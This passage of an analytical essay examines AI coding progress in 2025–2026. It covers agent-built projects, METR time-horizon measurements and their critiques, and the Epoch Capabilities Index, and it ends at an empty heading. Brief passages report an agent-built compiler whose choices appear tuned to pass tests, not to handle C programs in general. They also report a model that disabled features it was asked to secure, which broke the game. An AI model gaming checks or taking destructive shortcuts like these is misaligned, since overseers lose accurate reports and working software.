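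The software around the models changed in the same weeks. OpenAI's November coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was the company's first model trained to carry a single task across several context windows, a context window being the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, Codex cuts the history down to the most important parts and continues in a fresh window. This lets it finish long tasks that would previously have failed when the window ran out. OpenAI also made the model the default in Codex, so programmers would have seen the agent improve even if they had changed nothing.

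Claude Code already had a version of this technique, so the technique cannot explain the delay Lambert noticed there. Still, by September, Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) credited the combination of new models and their harnesses for the gain in reliability.

Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that people had also learned to use the models more effectively and had better tools and guardrails. On this view, programmers were partly catching up with abilities the models already had, which some people call a coding overhang. Karpathy's impression was that the models had improved first, and that their intelligence was suddenly well ahead of the tools and working habits around them. Separating these causes would require running the old models in the new harnesses and the new models in the old ones.

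### Three programs that agents built

A finished program is better evidence than an impression of one's own productivity, because other people can run it and read the code. Three projects from early 2026 came with enough detail to compare:

- Cursor, a coding startup, had agents build a web browser. Its engineer describes the work in an interview with Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*.
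- Anthropic had agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The account is by Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.
- METR (2026) had an agent recreate two card-based video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text-only versions.

| | Browser | Compiler | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
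| Agents at once | About 2,000 at peak | 16 | 1 |
| Length of run | About a week | Two weeks | 26 million tokens (Slay the Spire), 4.4 million (Balatro) |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens | Just under $20,000 | About $20 and $6 |
| Human input | Harness and specifications; no steering during a run | Tests, tools and fixes to the harness | Written specifications, one of them revised after a poor first attempt |
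| Size | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Core rules, with one character or one deck |
| Checks | Loads Wikipedia, GitHub and CNN | Passes 99% of most test suites; builds Linux | About two hours of play each |
| Main defects | No working JavaScript; some borrowed components | Inefficient output; relies on another compiler for one step | Missing events, faulty cards, clumsy interface |

### Cursor's browser and its critic

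Wilson Lin, the engineer, began the browser in November as a personal project to test the new models. Single agents made good progress, so he moved to a large team of agents. Planning agents divided the work into tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. Once a run had started, Lin could only stop it. He had supplied the official web specifications for the agents to consult and had taught them to compare screenshots of their pages with a correct image. In its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor singled out GPT-5.2 as much better at long autonomous work, including keeping focus and avoiding drift.

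Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works", in a post with over 6 million views. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) published a rebuttal, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and the critic went back through 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had linked to the code but had not identified any version that worked.

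Cursor then published a newer version that fixed the build, and on 23 January Willison published an interview in which Lin demonstrated the browser. The pages it loaded were usable but slow. One agent had switched JavaScript off because it was unfinished. The agents had copied in an existing library for some of the page layout, so the browser was not entirely "from scratch". Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. He had deliberately allowed small errors into the code, because requiring every commit to compile would have held up the other agents. That may explain some of the failures that embedding-shapes found, but readers could not check this from Cursor's announcement.

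The critic then built a competing browser by steering a single Codex agent for three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it displays web pages with their styling and uses no outside libraries for Rust, the programming language of both browsers. Willison puts its length at 20,000 lines of code and that of Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million. The two browsers differ in scope, but the comparison suggests that lines of code and numbers of agents are poor measures of what a project has achieved. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a comment on Cursor's post, Willison recalled predicting earlier that month that AI would build a full browser by 2029. Neither of these is a full browser.

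### Anthropic's C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents worked on a shared codebase without internet access. Each agent claimed a task by creating a text file, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and started again in a new session.

The agents wrote the compiler's code themselves, but Carlini, an expert, worked out how to keep them productive. He put most of his effort into their tests and tools, and stepped in when they got stuck. On the Linux kernel, all 16 agents kept running into the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini had GCC, a long-established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler handle the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the new compiler's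 smaller share of the files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, but the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are off. It also relies on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that step is over 60 kilobytes and Linux has a limit of 32. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke existing features, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

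Anthropic sells the model, so an outside review is useful. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who has had a long career in compilers, calls the project a milestone, comparable to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early on. Lattner saw nothing novel in the design, which follows GCC and LLVM, two well-known compilers. Some choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general, and bug reports appeared to confirm this. The 99% pass rate therefore probably overstates how well the compiler would handle unfamiliar code.

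This case also provides some evidence about timing, because Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real projects, while the compiler Opus 4.6 produced could compile some. Opus 4.5 was thus a clear advance, and another followed within months. But Carlini was also developing a new harness, which may account for part of the latest improvement.

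### METR's games

The METR researcher who ran this test chose the two games because they seemed far beyond current agents, and had guessed that each would take an experienced engineer a few months. Opus 4.6, in a very simple harness, produced mostly playable versions of both. In Slay the Spire, the researcher defeated the final boss, with some cheating to reach it faster. But the map didn't show clearly which points connected, and the shop let players remove two cards per visit when the rules allow one. The researcher estimated that a person would need 2 to 8 weeks to reach the same quality, though some colleagues thought it would take less time.

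METR also reported that the Balatro result came from a second attempt. The first produced an awkward interface, so the researcher wrote clearer instructions for it. The researcher then asked for complete versions of both games. In the first runs, Slay the Spire had obvious flaws in how players progress, and Balatro was unplayable. The success therefore depended on reducing the scope of the task.

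In July 2026, the researcher examined Slay the Spire again and found more problems, mostly ones that take a long time or an experienced player to notice. The researcher had the impression that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, while a first look at a person's work is more reliable. If that is right, a few hours of play or a short demonstration will make an agent's work seem better than it is.

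### What a few successes can establish

These projects show that by early 2026, agents could turn a specification into a large, partly working program, with people contributing little or none of the code. We can't infer from them how often an agent would succeed, because people are more likely to publicise a working browser than an abandoned one, and all three teams chose tasks that suit agents. Browsers, compilers and existing games have written rules, plenty of documentation and quick ways to check the result. Carlini was looking for "what LLMs can just barely achieve". Luu also found that results vary a good deal between runs, so the same agent might fail at a second attempt. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to fix the tasks in advance and count every failure.

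The projects are even weaker evidence of a sudden change, because only one of the three, Carlini's compiler, has a record of earlier attempts by older models. Agents built a browser in January and might have built a worse one in September, but Cursor didn't begin that project until November.

### Spawn, a game that agents maintain

By October 2026, agents were working around the clock to maintain Spawn, a live online game whose players change its world by describing what they want. Jacob Sansbury, who is building it, reports that a swarm of agents running Claude Fable develops the game and that their tokens cost over $3 million a month. That would pay for about 150 of Carlini's compilers. It is thirty times the company's payroll, which must therefore be around $100,000 a month.

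The agents change the live code directly and release updates hourly. About 60% of their work starts from an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. When a player runs into a bug, the fix usually arrives within an hour. Undoing a broken change takes 30 seconds. Sansbury credits Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 with making this possible, and finds Opus 5.5 not quite good enough. GPT-6 Astra did worse when the company asked it to apply the fixes from a security review. It turned off the insecure features instead of fixing them, and everything in the game stopped working.

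Sansbury is promoting his own company, and the account doesn't include a comparison with human developers. But Willison tried the game on his phone and within a few minutes had a castle and a dragon he could ride around it. He thought the approach was working surprisingly well for a game, but had trouble imagining it for software where mistakes are more serious.

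## Measurements of how long a task AI can complete

METR measures how often AI agents succeed by giving every model the same tasks and counting every failure. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR has results for models released since 2019, so we can check whether Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

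Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. They worked in five steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single actions that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each.
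2. They timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
3. They had each model attempt each task about eight times in a simple harness. A program scored the attempts, and the researchers converted each score into a success or a failure.
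4. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. They read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has this formula:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, which gives:

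80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a quarter as long, so *β* was about 1. With these values, the formula predicts a 20% success rate on tasks of about four hours.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new measurements, lists a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, contrary to the simplest version of the compounding argument, in which an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of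 work. Under that assumption, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was closer to a fifth.

### The original trend

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

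Kwa and colleagues classified a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32. This supports the idea that agents can complete longer tasks by recovering from errors as well as by making fewer of them.

The researchers already suspected that progress had sped up. Using only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of about three months, but they had too few models to rely on it. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reasoning training might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump. The trend had therefore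 steepened slightly before the November 2025 models came out.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR replaced its task set and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new version, which adds 73 tasks and removes 15. METR also corrected the human time, the task itself or both for 53 tasks. Brackets in this table show confidence intervals.

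| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time, whole period | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days [129 to 211] | 131 days [107 to 161] |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes [4.0 to 16.1] | 3.6 minutes [1.6 to 7.5] |
| o3 | 94 minutes [48 to 165] | 121 minutes [74 to 201] |
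| GPT-5 | 138 minutes [68 to 281] | 214 minutes [117 to 480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes [110 to 1,268] | 320 minutes [170 to 729] |

The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell by more than half, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

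METR also moved to new testing software, but that lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 only slightly, from 289 minutes to 270 on the old tasks.

### Whether Opus 4.5 was off trend

We can test for a jump by taking an earlier model's horizon and growing it at the trend rate until the day of Opus 4.5's release:

predicted horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 138 minutes. With the first version's doubling time since 2023, 165 days, the trend gives 138 × 2^(109/165), or about 218 minutes, for Opus 4.5. METR measured 289 minutes, a third above the trend and a level the trend would have reached about two months later.

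With the revised figures, the predicted horizon for Opus 4.5 is 214 × 2^(109/131), or about 381 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, which puts the model 16% below the trend, or about a month late. Most of the change from the original comparison comes from GPT-5, whose horizon rose far more than that of Opus 4.5 when METR changed the tasks. Someone looking at the graph in December 2025 could reasonably have seen a jump, but the data no longer showed one by the end of January.

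Starting from a single model is a simplification, since an error in that model's horizon carries over into the prediction. Other starting points give different answers:

| Starting model | Days before Opus 4.5 | Prediction, first version (measured: 289) | Prediction, revision (measured: 320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 109 | 218 minutes | 381 minutes |
| o3 | 222 | 239 minutes | 392 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 273 | 176 minutes | 254 minutes |

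Opus 4.5 beats both versions of the trend if we start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company. The result also depends on the doubling time. If we start from GPT-5 but use the faster rates since 2024, the first version predicts 276 minutes, almost exactly what METR measured. The revision predicts about 500 minutes, and Opus 4.5 falls well short of that.

All these predictions lie within the confidence intervals for Opus 4.5, so we can't tell from the data whether it was ahead of, on or behind the trend. The intervals overstate the uncertainty when we compare two models. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so they trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's position. But this helps less with a model that can complete nearly all the tasks, since its horizon depends on the few that are too long for it.

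GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days before Opus 4.5, shows no sign of a jump. Its horizon was 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411, while the same calculation from GPT-5 gives about 214. METR concluded that the growth it measured over 2025 was consistent with historical trends.

The horizon at 80% success had been growing more slowly than the horizon at 50%. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 20 for the best earlier models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the 50% horizon rose from 59 to 137 minutes, doubling about every 135 days. The 80% horizon rose only from about 15 to 25 minutes, a rate of doubling about every 220 days.

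In the formula, the 50% horizon *h* can rise without raising the 80% horizon if *β* falls. For example, if *h* doubles from 60 to 120 minutes while *β* falls from 1 to two-thirds, the 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes. The model completes more long tasks but is no more reliable on short ones. METR's graph could therefore show a large gain at 50% without a gain in reliability, which complicates the idea that programmers noticed such a gain.

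### The series reaches its limit

The next large step came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours. If the horizon had grown from Opus 4.5's at the revised rates, it would have reached about 8 hours at the slower rate and 9.5 at the faster one. This was a bigger departure from the trend than most of the calculations give for Opus 4.5, but it is even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in early March, so its figures from January and later aren't perfectly comparable.

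The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that METR had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

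Longer tasks might not solve the problem, because task length becomes a less clear concept as projects grow. A person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, so dividing the work among several people wouldn't help much. But a team can usually break a month-long project into pieces. Cotra suspects that many such projects are collections of shorter tasks, in which case agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size. METR already excludes the most obvious cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra doubts that large projects divide so neatly, since people work better when they understand the whole. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a team, rather than one person, would take.

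### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended.

The time horizon was still growing exponentially. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

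This doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the revised estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. As a rough check, going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour week requires 2.9 doublings. At this pace, that would take about ten and a half months, until early October 2026. A steady trend from late 2025 is therefore enough to explain where models stood a year later, although METR used different tasks at the start and end of that period.

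Models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than humans when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Reasoning training requires answers that a program can check, and neither task has them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A time horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and we can't assume that a model could do a week's work in every skilled job.

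### Objections to the human times

In the revised set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the times in the whole set are estimates. The long tasks matter most for judging Opus 4.5 and its successors. If METR's estimates for these tasks are too high, the newest models appear better than they are and the trend appears too steep.

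The measured times also understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail, because METR normally calculates a task's length from successful attempts alone. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation to test how much it matters. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

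The check couldn't cover errors that grow with task length. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, and they would have finished faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. For now, the evidence supports the general pace of growth much better than it supports a claim that one model was 33% above the trend.

### Objections to the tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and an automatic check, and people can do them without knowing the history of a project. Kwa and colleagues rated each of the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether it involved a novel situation or a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points below what the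 task's length alone would predict.

However, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the tidier half. METR takes this as evidence that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. That is reasonable for the tasks METR tested, but they didn't include the messiest kinds of real work.

Time horizons also depend on whose completion times are used to measure task length. Contractors who fixed issues in METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched those expected from their horizons and the contractors' times, but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a newcomer. An expert who knows the code might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes, and many of the programmers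 who praised Opus 4.5 were experts working on their own projects.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts built on METR's graph greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the time horizons implied by METR's graph were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam took the implied horizons from estimates that convert a model's ECI score into a time horizon, not from METR's own measurements. If the companies' figures reflect the speed of their own staff, the difference in speed between newcomers and maintainers could account for much of the gap. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which a fixed difference in speed would not explain.

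### Objections to the curve

The logistic curve is a convenient description, and METR has no theory of why success should fall in exactly that way. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the logistic curve with an exponential one on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Under the exponential curve, success decays with human time as it would if errors occurred at a constant rate. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so the choice between them seems to matter little overall.

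Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, criticize the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

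The flexible curve also predicted success better on tasks that the researchers had held back. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so METR's figures for GPT-4 and similar models are less reliable than they look. The 50% horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are well past the flat stretch. But the leading models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 have 80% horizons of 15 to 25 minutes, which fall inside it. This is a reason for interpreting the slow growth in 80% horizons cautiously.

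Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they calculated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's graph. So the graph may show models' relative ability well even where its minutes and hours are misleading.

### Whether growth will level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 leading models in the first version of the data, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons over time. This kind of curve rises ever faster until its midpoint, the inflection point, and then levels off. In their fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, months before the programmers' reports.

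Their explanation is that two technologies took turns driving progress. In simplified form, their model is:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from pretraining and other non-reasoning training, while reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own S-shaped curve, and because the two are multiplied, a fast rise in one can hide a slowdown in the other. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off after the last curve passes its midpoint. In their fit to METR's data, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning ability was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. They would expect growth to slow after that unless a new breakthrough sustained it.

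The single S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-shaped curve, as its proponents partly acknowledge. Their method minimises errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons count most, while METR minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. They also tested each curve on the same 15 models used to fit it. METR objects that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust the June 2025 date, but it also means METR's data at the time couldn't rule out a later slowdown.

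Newer measurements are strong evidence against the single curve. An S-shaped curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. With the inflection point in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes, the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. METR's December estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that, at 289 minutes, although its interval extended down to 110. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, though METR measured that model on the revised tasks.

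The two-part model is harder to test. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, with no sign of a slowdown, but only five months had passed since the predicted midpoint for reasoning. Pretraining loss had also begun to fall much faster in early 2026. Under this model, that could be the new breakthrough needed to sustain growth, so continued growth would not prove the model wrong. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and wrote the paper to show how fragile the forecasts are. Like Epoch AI, they link the faster progress in 2025 to the first reasoning models of 2024.

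## Indices that combine many benchmarks

By early 2026, the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. An index that combines many benchmarks can stay useful for longer, because new, harder tests can be added as models master the old ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best available models stayed on trend through late 2025, but Anthropic's models, taken alone, did not.

### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

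Comparing models across several years is difficult because a test that suits an old model is too easy for a new one. The method in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gets around this by using models from the years between, which have taken both easy and hard tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

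score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. The slope *a* is large if the questions are about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. For a single question, the same formula gives the chance that the model answers it correctly.

In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 per point:

| Capability | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 |
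|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Going from 145 to 150 on the index adds 23 percentage points to the benchmark score, while going from 155 to 160 adds only 7. Judged by this benchmark alone, progress would seem to have slowed. The index corrects for this by in effect giving more weight to gains near the top or bottom of a test.

Capability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, training compute or human working times.

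The benchmark scores determine only relative positions. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any predictions, and neither does stretching the scale if the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by choosing two values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

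Summarizing each model with a single number is a simplification, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. There were exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the same data, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This matters for late 2025 because a Claude model could be the best at programming and still rank below its rivals on the index.

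### The break of 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that progress on the index had nearly doubled in speed. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had led the index at some point since December 2021. The errors were smallest when the lines met at 8 April 2024, out of 5,000 possible dates. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

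Epoch AI repeated the fit on randomly resampled data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The bent line beat a straight one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

The date of the bend is odd because even the latest date in its interval, 19 August, comes before OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. A later version of the analysis may explain why. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models without requiring the lines to meet. The best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by about 14.

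When the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. At the old pace, the best score would have taken almost nine months to rise that much. Scores therefore jumped with the new models and then rose faster than before. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow a jump must steepen well before the first reasoning model to reach the later scores, so the April date is probably an artifact of the method.

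Ho and colleagues also examined how quickly their method would detect such a break. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the simulated pace was constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A doubling that began in November 2025 should therefore have shown up by the spring of 2026, but a single detection would have been weak evidence that the pace had changed.

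### Which curve predicts later models best

The December analysis compared a bent line with a straight one but did not account for the possibility that progress had been speeding up smoothly. Epoch AI addressed this in an April 2026 study by trying eight curves: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one optional bend, and five curves that steepen steadily. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a particular date.

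A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to models released up to a cutoff date and measured the curve's errors on models released in the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. For the index, the first cutoff was June 2024, before any reasoning model existed.

The study applied this test to four measures:

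| Measure | Best prediction | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Separate lines | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Separate lines | Yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines | Yes |
| WeirdML V2, unusual machine-learning problems | Single line | No |

On any one of the first three measures, some of the steepening curves fit almost as well as the separate lines, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of work that reasoning training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

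The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The study also could not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because developers were using more inference compute in the same months and a comparison between the two groups of models reflects both changes.

None of the eight curves allowed for a second break, so the study did not test directly for one in late 2025.

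### Late 2025 on the index

Four models led the index between August and December 2025. Brackets show 90% intervals. GPT-5 has none because its score fixes the scale.

| Model | Release | Score | Epoch AI's trend on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 150.3 [148.9 to 152.5] | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 [151.3 to 155.1] | 154.1 |
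| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 [153.0 to 157.2] | 155.0 |

The best score rose by 5.1 points in the 126 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro. That is a rate of 14.7 points a year, which has been the usual pace since 2024.

Epoch AI fitted its trend to these same models, which partly explains the close match. A fairer check uses only earlier models. A straight line through the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.0 points a year and reaches 155.1 on 11 December, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The exact match is luck, since the interval for that score is four points wide and the same line is more than two points too high for GPT-5 Pro. The check also uses scores that Epoch AI has since revised. Even so, extending the line in August would have given a good forecast of December's best score.

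Progress was less regular within those four months. The record rose by 0.3 points between 7 August and 17 November, then by 4.8 points, the equivalent of four months of normal progress, between 18 November and 11 December. A programmer who always used the best model available would have noticed almost no improvement in September and October and a great deal at the end of the year, even though the underlying trend had not changed.

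The step looks smaller when the standard versions are compared. GPT-5.2 Pro spends more computation on each question than the standard GPT-5.2, which scored 153.3. From the standard GPT-5 to the standard GPT-5.2, scores rose at a rate of 9.6 points a year. A one-point difference is also within the range of Epoch AI's revisions. In its December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in the later data GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. Epoch AI has since changed the statistical model behind the index, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

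### Anthropic's models taken alone

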